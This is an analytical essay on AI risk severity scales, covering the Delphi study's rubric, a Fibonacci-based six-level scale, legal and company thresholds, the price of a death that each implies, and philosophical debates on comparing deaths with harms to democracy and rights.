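The best-known severity table is based on a 2023 framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, and on severity scales that Simon Mylius published in 2024. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a scale of this type, with ten kinds of harm and levels from 1 to 5, to rate past incidents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* adapted that scale for harms that might happen by 2030. The version here shows four of that study's ten columns in shortened form.

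| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained leak of basic data at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
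| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Data on more than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

The other six columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination and human rights. There is no column for loss of control itself.

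Some of the classes group harms oddly. A leak of two million customers' addresses is "severe", the same class as an accident that kills 100,000 people. Election interference is "minor", the same class as nonfatal injuries.

The surveys about giving up free elections provide a rough check on the fourth level. In the hypothetical country of 50 million people, the price of a year without free elections ranged from $216 billion to $1,360 billion. Even the lowest figure is more than 20 times the top of the "severe" range for financial loss. At $14.2 million per death, however, these prices equal about 15,000 to 96,000 deaths, well inside the "severe" range for physical harm. The democracy column is therefore roughly consistent with the deaths column, but neither is consistent with the financial column.

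### What 272 experts did with the table

The researchers used the table in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, from fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

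For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely each was over the next five years. The expert did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks and once assuming that they take "pragmatic" ones.

The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if no new measures are taken. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and concentration of power at 18.0%. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

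These estimates are averages of AI risk specialists' personal beliefs. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. Part of the gap comes from the definition, since one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than 1 million. Part may come from the participants, since specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do.

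The study also ranks risks by average severity, and the top five are almost tied. Weapons and cyberattacks score 3.49 and false information scores 3.44, although their chances of catastrophe are 21.0% and 12.8%. Averaging the level numbers treats a catastrophe (level 5) as only a quarter worse than a severe event (level 4), but in the physical harm column a catastrophe starts at 10,000 times as many victims as a severe event. The chance of catastrophe is more useful than the average, but its meaning depends on how catastrophe is defined.

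#### Lock-in and a million deaths

The researchers acknowledge that harms in the same class might not be equally bad. For example, they put authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can later remove, in the top class with 1 million deaths, but they say it might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths.

The correction wouldn't change any expert's rating, because lock-in is already in the top class and that class has no ceiling. It could change the order of the risks in expected harm. Suppose every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks killed 1 million people, and every catastrophe from concentrated power was a lock-in. If a lock-in is as bad as 1 million deaths, the expected harms are close:

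- Weapons and cyberattacks: 0.21 × 1 million = 210,000 deaths
- Concentration of power: 0.18 × 1 million = 180,000 deaths

If a lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, the second figure becomes 18 million, more than 80 times the first. The researchers think a separate Delphi study could seek agreement on which harms belong at each level.

#### Victims without a column

One of the 24 risks is the mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient. None of the ten columns covers harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left the results for this risk out of their charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. They expect the study also undercounts harm to animals.

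### The price of a death in the Delphi rubric

"Substantial" harm begins at one casualty or $1 million, and "severe" harm at 100 casualties or $100 million. Both boundaries imply a rate of $1 million per casualty. "Catastrophic" harm begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Taken literally, these rates mean a life is worth a tenth as much in an enormous disaster as in a small one, but people who treat large disasters differently usually want stricter limits on them.

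The catastrophic class originally began at $10 billion, which implied an even lower figure of $10,000 per death. Before the survey, six people tested it by thinking aloud while they filled it in. They found the $10 billion threshold too low, partly because some AI-related damage already exceeds that amount each year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion, which also multiplied the implied value of a life by ten, although nobody had been discussing that value. The change left a gap between classes, so a loss of $50 billion now belongs to none of them.

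The catastrophic class would have to start at $1 trillion to keep the rate at $1 million, or at $14.2 trillion for the rate to match the American value of a statistical life.

The low financial boundary matters because experts were told to use the highest severity level whenever several kinds of harm were possible, according to the results page of MIT FutureTech, the research group at the center of the study. A loss of $100 billion is therefore enough to count as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies.

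The 2021 Texas blackout would be classed as "catastrophic" because its losses are commonly estimated at $130 billion. Its estimated 702 excess deaths and the cities left without power would each put it only in the "severe" class. A disaster that killed a million people would almost certainly also cost more than $100 billion, so the death count would rarely decide whether an event reaches the top class.

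Experts were asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years, so the harm didn't have to come from a single disaster either. If public access to a model like Mythos Preview added $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, as Anterola and colleagues roughly estimated, the added cost would pass $100 billion in about 18 months.

Some experts reasoned in yearly or worldwide totals. One wrote that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Another added up the losses of companies that make bad decisions because an AI system works poorly for some groups, and asked whether to subtract the gains of companies that profit. The same expert described a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. The expert was unsure whether to count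 all those deaths or only the additional ones compared with another test, and the choice could move the harm up or down a class.

The 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe may therefore include some that would cause huge financial losses but not a million deaths. The researchers say that experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it is easy to quantify, and that small changes to the table could move a risk across the 10% line. They also write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But the two frameworks they cite are for dams and mainly limit loss of life, so those limits don't fit a class that financial loss alone can reach.

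### A scale made from Fibonacci numbers

The six-level scale in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* comes closer to a true common metric, because its makers first set the number of deaths at each level and then looked for equal amounts of other harms. They derived the deaths from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The top of level 1 is the eighth Fibonacci number, 21, and the top of each later level is the previous top multiplied by the next number in the sequence:

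- Level 1: 21
- Level 2: 21 × 34 = 714
- Level 3: 714 × 55 = 39,270
- Level 4: 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
- Level 5: 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

These values, once rounded, are the lower bounds of levels 2 to 6. Higher levels cover wider ranges, which is meant to reflect how harm from AI can cascade through society. This widening is a design choice, not a finding about disasters, and the researchers chose where to start the sequence because it gave practical numbers.

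The table shows where each level begins, with the implied price of a death added.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death | People out of work for a year or more | Social disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 300 | Large protests that disrupt the economy |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | 6,000 | Riots and violence in several cities |
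| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | 200,000 | Widespread rioting, martial law |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | 12 million | Severe destabilization of several states |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | 15,000 | Breakdown of order in dozens of countries |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million | Most people can't earn enough to live | Collapse of civilization |

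Four of the six levels equate one death with $10 million of damage, fairly close to the American figure of $14.2 million. Level 4 is an exception, but its printed starting point for damage looks like a misprint for $400 billion. The job losses support this reading. At levels 1 to 4, one death equals about 300 people out of work for a year, and at levels 1 to 3 each of those people corresponds to about $33,000 of damage. At level 4 the figure drops to $3,300, but with $400 billion it would be $33,000 again. Hurricane Katrina, listed as an example of level 3, also did over $100 billion of damage, far above the printed starting point of level 4.

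The 15,000 unemployed at level 5 must be a mistake too, since level 4 begins at 12 million. At 300 per death, the figure should be about a billion.

A rate of $10 million per death doesn't work at Level 6, where 500 million deaths would equal a loss of $5,000 trillion, many times the value of everything people own. No constant rate can apply across a scale that extends to the collapse of civilization, because the equivalent financial loss would exceed the world's total wealth long before the deaths reached their maximum.

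A regulator can debate the rate for jobs by asking whether 300 people who each lose a year's work have together suffered as much as one person who dies. The row for social disruption is much harder to check because it gives no amounts. Martial law is at the same level as 700 deaths, but it could last a weekend in one province or ten years in a whole country. Level 4 also lists both Brexit and the Iraq War as examples, and many people who voted for Brexit would not call it a harm.

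The Texas blackout's severity level depends on which column and estimate are used. The estimate of 702 deaths puts it at level 3 by a margin of two deaths, while the official toll of 246 puts it at level 2. The $130 billion loss puts it at level 4 as printed, or at level 3 if the misprint is corrected.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a single threshold instead of a series of levels. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Treating these two limits as equivalent implies an exchange rate of $20 million per person killed or seriously injured.

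OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. The lowest readings, 2,000 people and $200 billion, imply $100 million per person. The wording is loose enough to also fit $22 million per person (9,000 people and $200 billion) or $450 million per person (2,000 people and $900 billion).

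For comparison with its results, the Delphi study cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. These thresholds imply an exchange rate of $200 million per death.

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi rubric, "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Delphi rubric, "substantial" | 1 casualty | $1 million | $1 million |
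| Six-level scale, level 1 | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million |
| SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 2,000 deaths or grave injuries | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion | $200 million |

The highest rate is 2,000 times the lowest. If these rates reflected careful judgements about the value of a life, they would show an unusually large disagreement among people who mostly work in the same field.

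### Are these really exchange rates?

The exchange rates implied by severity classes are mostly unintended. As with Germany's criteria for reporting accidents, the drafters may have chosen the thresholds for deaths and money without comparing them. The Delphi researchers raised one monetary boundary tenfold because pilot testers thought the sum was too small to call catastrophic, so the new boundary doesn't show how much the researchers think a life is worth.

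Writers who had an exchange rate in mind would apply it at every boundary, apart from slips and physical limits, so one test of whether a rate was intended is whether it stays constant. The rate is fairly constant in the six-level scale, and its makers also say they translated deaths into equal levels of other harms. The Delphi rubric fails the test because its rate falls from $1 million to $100,000. SB 53 and OpenAI's framework can't be tested this way because each has only one boundary.

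Some thresholds also combine deaths with injuries. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death. Its rate is $20 million per death if all 50 victims die. If they all survive with serious injuries, and each injury counts as a tenth of a death, as in the EU's railway statistics, the threshold is equivalent to five deaths and the rate rises to $200 million per death. The word "casualties" in the Delphi rubric creates the same problem, since it often includes the wounded.

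The monetary figures also cover different losses. SB 53 counts only property damage, so a cyberattack that stopped factories for a week but broke nothing might not reach $1 billion under the law, however much output the country lost. OpenAI's "economic damage" would presumably include that output. Converting both figures into a price per death treats them as if they measured the same losses.

Even an unintended exchange rate has consequences once people use the table. A developer who wants to keep a scenario out of the catastrophic class has to keep losses below $100 billion and deaths below a million, and will find the death limit much easier to meet. Drafters can avoid the worst surprises by taking a few minutes before publication to divide one column by another at every class boundary.

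### When harms pile up

The worst-category rule can make a valuable safeguard look worthless. Suppose an AI-enabled attack on hospitals costs $150 billion, kills 5,000 patients and exposes the records of 10 million people. The attack is catastrophic on the Delphi rubric because of its financial cost. A safeguard that saved all 5,000 patients and protected every record would leave the rating unchanged, so a developer who judged safeguards by their effect on the rating would have no reason to pay for it.

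The rule can also put an event in too low a class when its harms reach a higher class only in combination. On the six-level scale, an event that kills 600 people, does $6 billion of damage and puts 180,000 people out of work for a year is below level 3 on every count. At the scale's exchange rates, the damage and the unemployment are each equivalent to about 600 deaths, so the total is equivalent to about 1,800 deaths, well inside level 3. This assumes that the $6 billion doesn't already include the lost wages.

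The rule will rarely put an event more than one class too low. Ten harms that each fall just short of a boundary add up to less than ten times the boundary amount, and the upper classes for deaths on both scales span far more than a factor of ten. This error is tolerable for a rough ranking, but not for testing a total against a limit.

Badly matched columns distort ratings more under the worst-category rule than under averaging, because the rule uses the highest rating, which often comes from a column whose boundaries are set too low. If assessors averaged the columns, one that was too lenient and one that was too strict might partly cancel out, but they can't under this rule. Adding a column can also raise an event's rating but never lower it, so a table with ten kinds of harm will tend to class more events as catastrophic than a table with three.

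Harms can also accumulate across scenarios, as they do in an ordinary risk matrix. Assessors using the six-level scale give each scenario a risk level from 0 to 9, and the summary shows only the highest level in each group so that mild scenarios don't dilute the worst one. A regulator would also need to read the separate table that counts the scenarios at each severity and likelihood.

### Doing without numbers

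In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) avoid most of these difficulties by using only the order of the severities. They argue that numerical scores for AI harms are frequently arbitrary. Curators of one incident database, for instance, often give the same incident different severity ratings because the information is incomplete. People may agree more easily on which of two harms is worse than on how much worse it is.

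Vei and colleagues' method starts from incidents in a public repository. Annotators record what kinds of harm each incident caused, and people such as affected users and domain experts can supply the severity order. For each kind of harm, a metric called AIH then measures how concentrated the incidents are along the severity scale. AIH is a variation on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Vei and colleagues found the highest concentrations for political and physical harms and recommend dealing with those first. They report that the ranking stayed stable when they changed the severity order, added errors to the annotations or used a different number of annotations.

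That stability is an advantage over the Delphi rubric, where a small change to one boundary can move a risk across the 10% line. But the method gives no total, so it can't show whether a model's expected harm is above a limit, and no exchange rate, so it can't show how many privacy breaches are as bad as a death. Past incidents also provide little information about harms that haven't happened yet, such as an engineered pandemic.

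The order of severity levels also cannot settle every ranking, and the Dutch letter grades have the same problem. Suppose half the incidents in one category are at the mildest level and half are at the worst, while all the incidents in another category are in the middle. To compare the two, an index must assume something about the distances between the levels, even if nobody has assigned them numbers.

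## The case against a single metric

Vei and colleagues avoid numerical severities for practical reasons, but some philosophers and lawyers object to them on principle. They argue that the right numbers don't exist, or that using them would be wrong.

### No unit, no ranking, no trading

The most modest version of the claim that deaths and lost freedoms "can't be compared" is that they are incommensurable, meaning that no single unit measures both. Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* gives justice and mercy as an example. People can still rank many cases without a shared unit. For instance, a state's policy of proportionate punishment does more for its legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket.

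A stronger claim is that some options can't be ranked against each other. Philosophers usually call two options incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. This is a bigger problem for a regulator than lacking a common unit, because a regulator can often manage without a unit but needs to know which of two outcomes is worse.

Others accept a ranking of harms but refuse to trade one for another. A surgeon may agree that five deaths are worse than one and still refuse to kill a healthy person whose organs would save five patients. James Griffin described a different barrier to trading: one value "trumps" another if any amount of the first outweighs any amount of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that one value can trump another even when both can be measured precisely.

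An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, election damage has no natural unit, but people may still be able to rank it against a death toll.

### Forty lives or a free press

The best-known argument that some options have no ranking comes from Joseph Raz, who compared a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem better either.

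The same argument works for AI safeguards. Suppose a regulator can require only one of two safeguards. The first prevents an expected 40 deaths a year from attacks on hospitals, and the second stops a government from using a model to spy on every journalist in the country. The regulator's advisers conclude that neither is better. Engineers then improve the hospital safeguard so that it prevents 41 deaths a year. If the two had been equally good, the improved version would now have to be better than the surveillance safeguard. But the advisers would probably not think that one additional life settles the choice. If they are right, the original safeguards were not equally good, even though neither was better than the other.

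However, the advisers may not know enough about how the surveillance would affect the country. With better information, they might see that one safeguard was better all along. Another explanation, from John Broome, is that "better" is vague, like "bald", so it may be neither true nor false that one safeguard is better. Chang rejects his argument because its central principle is plausible only if the values in question can be measured in units. Of these possibilities, ignorance matters most to a regulator because more research could remedy it.

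Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She argues for a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Applied to the safeguards, her argument starts with a hospital safeguard that prevents only one broken arm a year. The surveillance safeguard is clearly better, so the two are comparable. The hospital safeguard is then improved in small steps until it prevents 40 deaths. Chang thinks such a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so the pair must still be comparable at the end. Critics suspect that this repeats the fallacy that a single grain of sand must be a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.

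The difference matters because Chang holds that nobody can justify a choice between incomparable options. If the safeguards are on a par, the regulator can reasonably choose either and then commit to it. Others, including Amartya Sen, require only that no alternative be better than the chosen option, so the regulator could justifiably choose either safeguard even if they were incomparable.

Letting the regulator choose either safeguard can lead to bad results over time. The regulator might start with the 41-death safeguard, replace it with the surveillance safeguard a year later, and then switch to the 40-death version. Each switch would be permissible, but the country would end up with a worse version of its original safeguard. This is a reason to fix a criterion in advance and keep to it.

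Uncertainty makes the problem harder, as Caspar Hare showed with a puzzle. Suppose an attack is equally likely to come from criminals or from a foreign state. Safeguard X would save 41 lives in a criminal attack and protect the press in a state attack. Safeguard Y would protect the press in a criminal attack and save 40 lives in a state attack. X seems better, since it has the same chance of protecting the press and the same chance of saving lives, but would save one more. Yet whoever attacks, X's result is no better than Y's, because a free press is on a par with either 40 or 41 lives. Hare would choose X, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have reached little consensus. A criterion that multiplies harms by probabilities assumes that Hare is right.

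### What people refuse to sell

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994) that people value things, events and relationships in ways that don't reduce to one larger value. He also makes what he considers a related but importantly different claim, that no single metric measures all human goods.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics*, Anderson (1993) rejects cost-benefit analysis on similar grounds. She holds that calling something good means roughly that it is rational to value it, and that people value different things with different attitudes. If comparing the overall worth of two goods would serve no practical purpose, she argues, there is no truth about which is worth more. In a later essay, she imagines a daughter who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson argues that in moral questions like this, people ordinarily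 consider what the daughter owes her mother and her friend, without comparing what the two are worth. A developer could think the same way about its duties not to endanger patients and not to corrupt elections.

Chang replies that people sometimes need to compare goods that Anderson thinks there is no good reason to compare. A regulator with money for only one safeguard may need to make such a comparison. Chang also argues that two goods can be comparable without sharing a common value. Anderson's argument is therefore more convincing against pricing every good than against ever ranking two of them.

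Raz gives another reason not to trade. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to put companionship and money on one scale is part of being a companion. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. Citizenship may be similar, since someone who would sell their vote at the right price arguably no longer treats it as a vote.

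Chang objects that Raz's argument makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions people take part in. That is a weakness for a criterion meant to apply in many countries. If vote-buying became normal somewhere, the argument would seem to give less reason to protect elections there, though they might need more protection.

Courts award money for injuries, but this doesn't settle whether the two are exchangeable. Radin (1993) distinguishes a commodified idea of compensation, in which harm and dollars are commensurable, from a noncommodified one, in which they aren't. A court that awards $1 million to a family after a death may be recognizing a wrong without claiming that the life was worth $1 million.

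### One death and a billion headaches

It may not be valid to add harms across people, even when the harms share a unit. Under the shipping weights, 100 minor injuries count as one death, and several philosophers reject this kind of sum.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a television technician who is trapped under equipment and getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss would be comparable to his pain. Frances Kamm gives a case in which a rescuer can save only one of two people, and saving the second would also cure a bystander's sore throat. She argues that the sore throat is irrelevant to the choice of whom to save.

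Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Smaller harms count, but only if each is serious enough compared with the gravest harm on the other side. Enough lost legs can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. If one AI safeguard would prevent a death and another would prevent 10 million bruises, Voorhoeve's rule would favor the first. British rail's weights would favor the second, because under them 10 million bruises count as 10,000 deaths.

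The standard reply uses a chain of small steps. Suppose it is worse for ten people to lose all their limbs than for one person to die, worse still for 100 people to suffer something slightly milder, and so on, with ten times as many people at each step. After nine steps, a billion people have a headache. If each step makes things worse, a billion headaches are worse than one death. If nine steps seem too few, the chain can have 90, with far more people at the end.

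One way to block the conclusion is to claim that two neighboring outcomes somewhere in the chain are on a par. They would have to stay on a par however many people suffered the milder harm, because otherwise a large enough number would restore the chain. Chang admits that this is generally implausible, since a big enough raise can make one of two careers that were on a par better than the other. She thinks it might still hold in chains like this one, which philosophers mostly discuss in connection with the size and quality of populations.

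Voorhoeve can accept every step and deny the conclusion because, on his view, a headache can be weighed against a slightly worse headache but not against a death. The drawback is that the right choice between two options may depend on which other options are available. A regulator could choose one safeguard over another and then have to reverse the decision because a third became available.

People often accept small chances of death for small benefits, which is a more serious difficulty for a risk criterion. Alastair Norcross makes this point with speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, but most people think it reasonable to accept some deaths for convenience. Similarly, almost anyone would accept a 1 in a billion risk of death to get rid of a headache. If a billion people each made that sensible choice, about one would die.

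Defenders of limits on adding up harms across people can answer that drivers mostly accept the risk for their own benefit, whereas an AI system may put one group at risk for the convenience of another without the first group's consent. These limits are most convincing when a few people face a high risk so that many others gain a small benefit, and least convincing when everyone shares both a tiny risk and the benefits. A cap on each person's risk, like the one in the rocket rules, protects the few who would face a high risk without forbidding all addition.

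### How severe is a violation of rights?

Human rights lawyers grade severity without adding up harms. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies judge an impact by how grave it is (scale), how many people it affects (scope) and whether anything can restore the victims to a position at least as good as before (remediability). A company that can't deal with every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irremediable if it waited.

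Suppose one AI system wrongly stops welfare payments to 100,000 people for a month, and another misidentifies a refugee, whom officials then deport to a country where he is tortured. The first harm has a wide scope, but back payments can repair much of it. The second affects one person but is extremely grave and irremediable. A company could call both severe, but the three tests don't show how many missed payments are as bad as one wrongful deportation. They are more useful for deciding which harms need attention than for checking whether total harm exceeds a limit.

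Alessandro Mantelero, who designs impact assessments for AI and human rights, rates the effect on each right separately and refuses to offset one right against another. A developer therefore cannot claim that better security cancels a loss of privacy. Rating rights separately still requires a way to judge which interferences are worse, and Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos address how to grade that severity.

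Judges still weigh separately graded rights against each other when they conflict, as when a newspaper publishes private information about a politician. They consider how much the story contributes to public debate and how deeply it intrudes, without giving either a number. But European human rights law treats the ban on torture as absolute, so no benefit can justify a violation. The legal tradition therefore supports refusing trade-offs for a few rights and comparing many others without a common unit.

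Practice is less developed than the law. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that capability thresholds are a poor fit for risks that a model's performance alone doesn't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. It cites Yeung (2025) on the conceptual and practical difficulties of translating such harms into the terms of risk management. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Rotolo, Ferrigno et al., 2025) proposes a framework for assessing these risks qualitatively under the EU's AI Act. But many people who work with high-risk AI don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically, according to interviews by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA).

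### Numbers for some harms, scenarios for others

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) proposes a compromise in which developers sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm and decide in advance which safeguards each tier requires. The memo comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which convened experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It recommends estimating likelihood and severity in numbers wherever possible. It identifies cybersecurity as the best candidate for such estimates, because there is a record of past attacks and minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones.

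They write that damage to fundamental rights or the information environment seems "inherently qualitative and difficult to quantitatively model". For such risks they recommend tiers based on scenarios, where the top tier is a harmful scenario that happens in full and lower tiers are partial versions of it. If scenarios don't work either, developers would use tiers based on capabilities.

They don't work out a scenario for elections, but one might look like this:

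- **Low tier:** Fake recordings of candidates circulate, and journalists expose them within a day.
- **Middle tier:** Fake recordings change the result of a local election, and a court orders a new vote.
- **Top tier:** Fake recordings decide a national election, and much of the country no longer accepts the government.

Using this list doesn't require putting a monetary value on democracy. But if the top tiers for elections and cyberattacks both require a developer to withdraw the model, the list implies that the harms in those tiers are similarly intolerable. The people who write the scenarios should therefore compare the tiers, as they would any other severity classes.

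Caputo and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding numbers: some estimates have error bars that are too wide, and some harms may be qualitative by nature. Better data could fix only the first problem. Elections may belong mainly in the first group, since researchers have produced prices for them that differ by a factor of about six across countries. Caputo and colleagues also describe some benefits of AI as "relatively incommensurable" with its risks, and say it is unclear how to compare economic growth with the lives that a terrorist attack might take.

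Some evidence suggests that harms disappear from a criterion when they don't fit its units. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares safety and compliance documents from four AI companies. OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, rated persuasion on its own scale from low to critical, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025, in the same revision that defined severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. It said it would handle the risk through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI included a similar category, harmful manipulation, in a document it wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU.

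Maynard names measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost as the four filters that determine which risks companies manage, so the lack of a suitable unit may not have been the decisive reason in this case. The example still supports giving hard-to-measure harms their own entry in a criterion, because otherwise a developer can leave them out without deciding that they are tolerable.

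### Three rules that avoid a common unit

Suppose a developer can release any of four invented versions of a model.

| Version | Expected deaths per year | Expected financial loss per year | Chance of costing a country a year of free elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | $0.5 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| B | 0.4 | $1 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| C | 0.1 | $0.5 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| D | 0.45 | $4.5 million | 1 in 125,000 |

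#### Separate limits

The simplest rule sets a separate limit for each harm, as the US launch rules do for public casualties and critical assets. A launch with half the permitted casualty risk still breaks the rules if it is too likely to disable a critical asset. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists other limits in the same rules, including 1 in a million for the risk to other aircraft and 1 in 100,000 for the launch worker most at risk, which is ten times the limit for a member of the public.

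Suppose the limits for the AI model are 0.5 deaths, $5 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing free elections. Version A fails on deaths and C fails on elections, while B and D pass. D is close to all three limits, but the rule cannot account for that. Adding a fourth kind of harm with its own limit would let the total rise further.

#### Lexical priority

Under lexical priority, one kind of harm comes first, and no amount of another can outweigh it. John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains. A developer who puts elections first has to choose version A, because it has the lowest chance of ending them. Compared with B, version A lowers that chance by 1 in a million but adds 0.2 expected deaths a year, and the developer would have to choose it even if it added 2,000.

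Almost any decision about a widely used model could slightly change the risk to elections, so a developer following a strict rule would rarely get as far as considering deaths. A more workable rule gives elections priority only until the risk to them falls below a limit. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, versions A, B and D qualify, and the developer chooses B because it has the fewest expected deaths of the three.

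#### Every reasonable set of weights

A third rule accepts a release only if its total harm passes under every reasonable set of weights. Suppose reasonable people value a death at anywhere from $5 million to $20 million, and a year of free elections at anywhere from 15,000 to 96,000 deaths, the range that the eight-country survey implied. The limit is 1 fatality equivalent a year. With the highest weights for money and elections, version D comes to

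0.45 + 4.5 ÷ 5 + 0.000008 × 96,000 = 2.12

The full ranges are:

- **A:** 0.64 to 0.80
- **B:** 0.48 to 0.79
- **C:** 0.43 to 2.12
- **D:** 0.80 to 2.12

Versions A and B pass under all the weights. C and D pass under some and fail under others, so the rule rejects them.

In a test against a limit, this rule is the same as a single metric with the most cautious exchange rates. Each harm can only add to the total, so a release that passes with the highest weight for every harm also passes with all the other weights. The result also depends on who decides which weights are reasonable. If the range includes the weights of people who think no number of lives saved would justify a year without elections, any release that poses any risk to elections fails.

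The rule is more useful when a developer compares releases. It ranks B above A because B causes less harm under every set of weights in the range. It doesn't rank B against C, because C is better if harm to elections gets the lowest weight and worse if it gets the highest. Similarly, Wlodek Rabinowicz describes two options as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one.

### Do separate limits imply exchange rates anyway?

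The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* discusses Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, who complain that any dollar value for a human life will be arbitrary, offensive or worse. Defenders of a common metric reply that regulators can't avoid exchange rates, because their decisions imply them. For example, an agency that approves a $100 million rule to save 20 lives, and rejects a $150 million rule to save another 20, has acted as if a life were worth between $5 million and $7.5 million. The Environmental Protection Agency's $6.1 million, which the article cites, falls within that range.

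The reply is convincing when the agency weighs a cost against a benefit, but separate limits are a harder test. In the example, they accept version D and reject A. If the developer were comparing a total with a single limit, D's total would have to be lower than A's. D has 0.15 fewer expected deaths but $4 million more in expected losses, so even if elections counted for nothing, a death would have to be worth more than

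$4 million ÷ 0.15 = $27 million

Now add a version E, with 0.1 expected deaths, $6 million in losses and the same risk to elections as B. The separate limits reject E and accept B. E has 0.3 fewer deaths and $5 million more in losses, so a death would have to be worth less than

$5 million ÷ 0.3 = $17 million

Each decision alone implies a range of exchange rates, but no constant rate fits all the limits, because it would have to be both above $27 million and below $17 million.

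This shows that someone can follow separate limits consistently without holding a hidden exchange rate. But for anyone who does accept an exchange rate, the limits can favor the more harmful option. At $20 million per death, A is less harmful than D and E is less harmful than B, but the limits accept D rather than A and B rather than E.

A defender of separate limits can answer that they are meant to guarantee each group some protection, not to minimize a total. The people who might die may not be those who would lose money. This is a good reason for a cap on deaths or on the risk to elections. It is less persuasive for two kinds of financial loss to the same companies, because a single total would protect them better.

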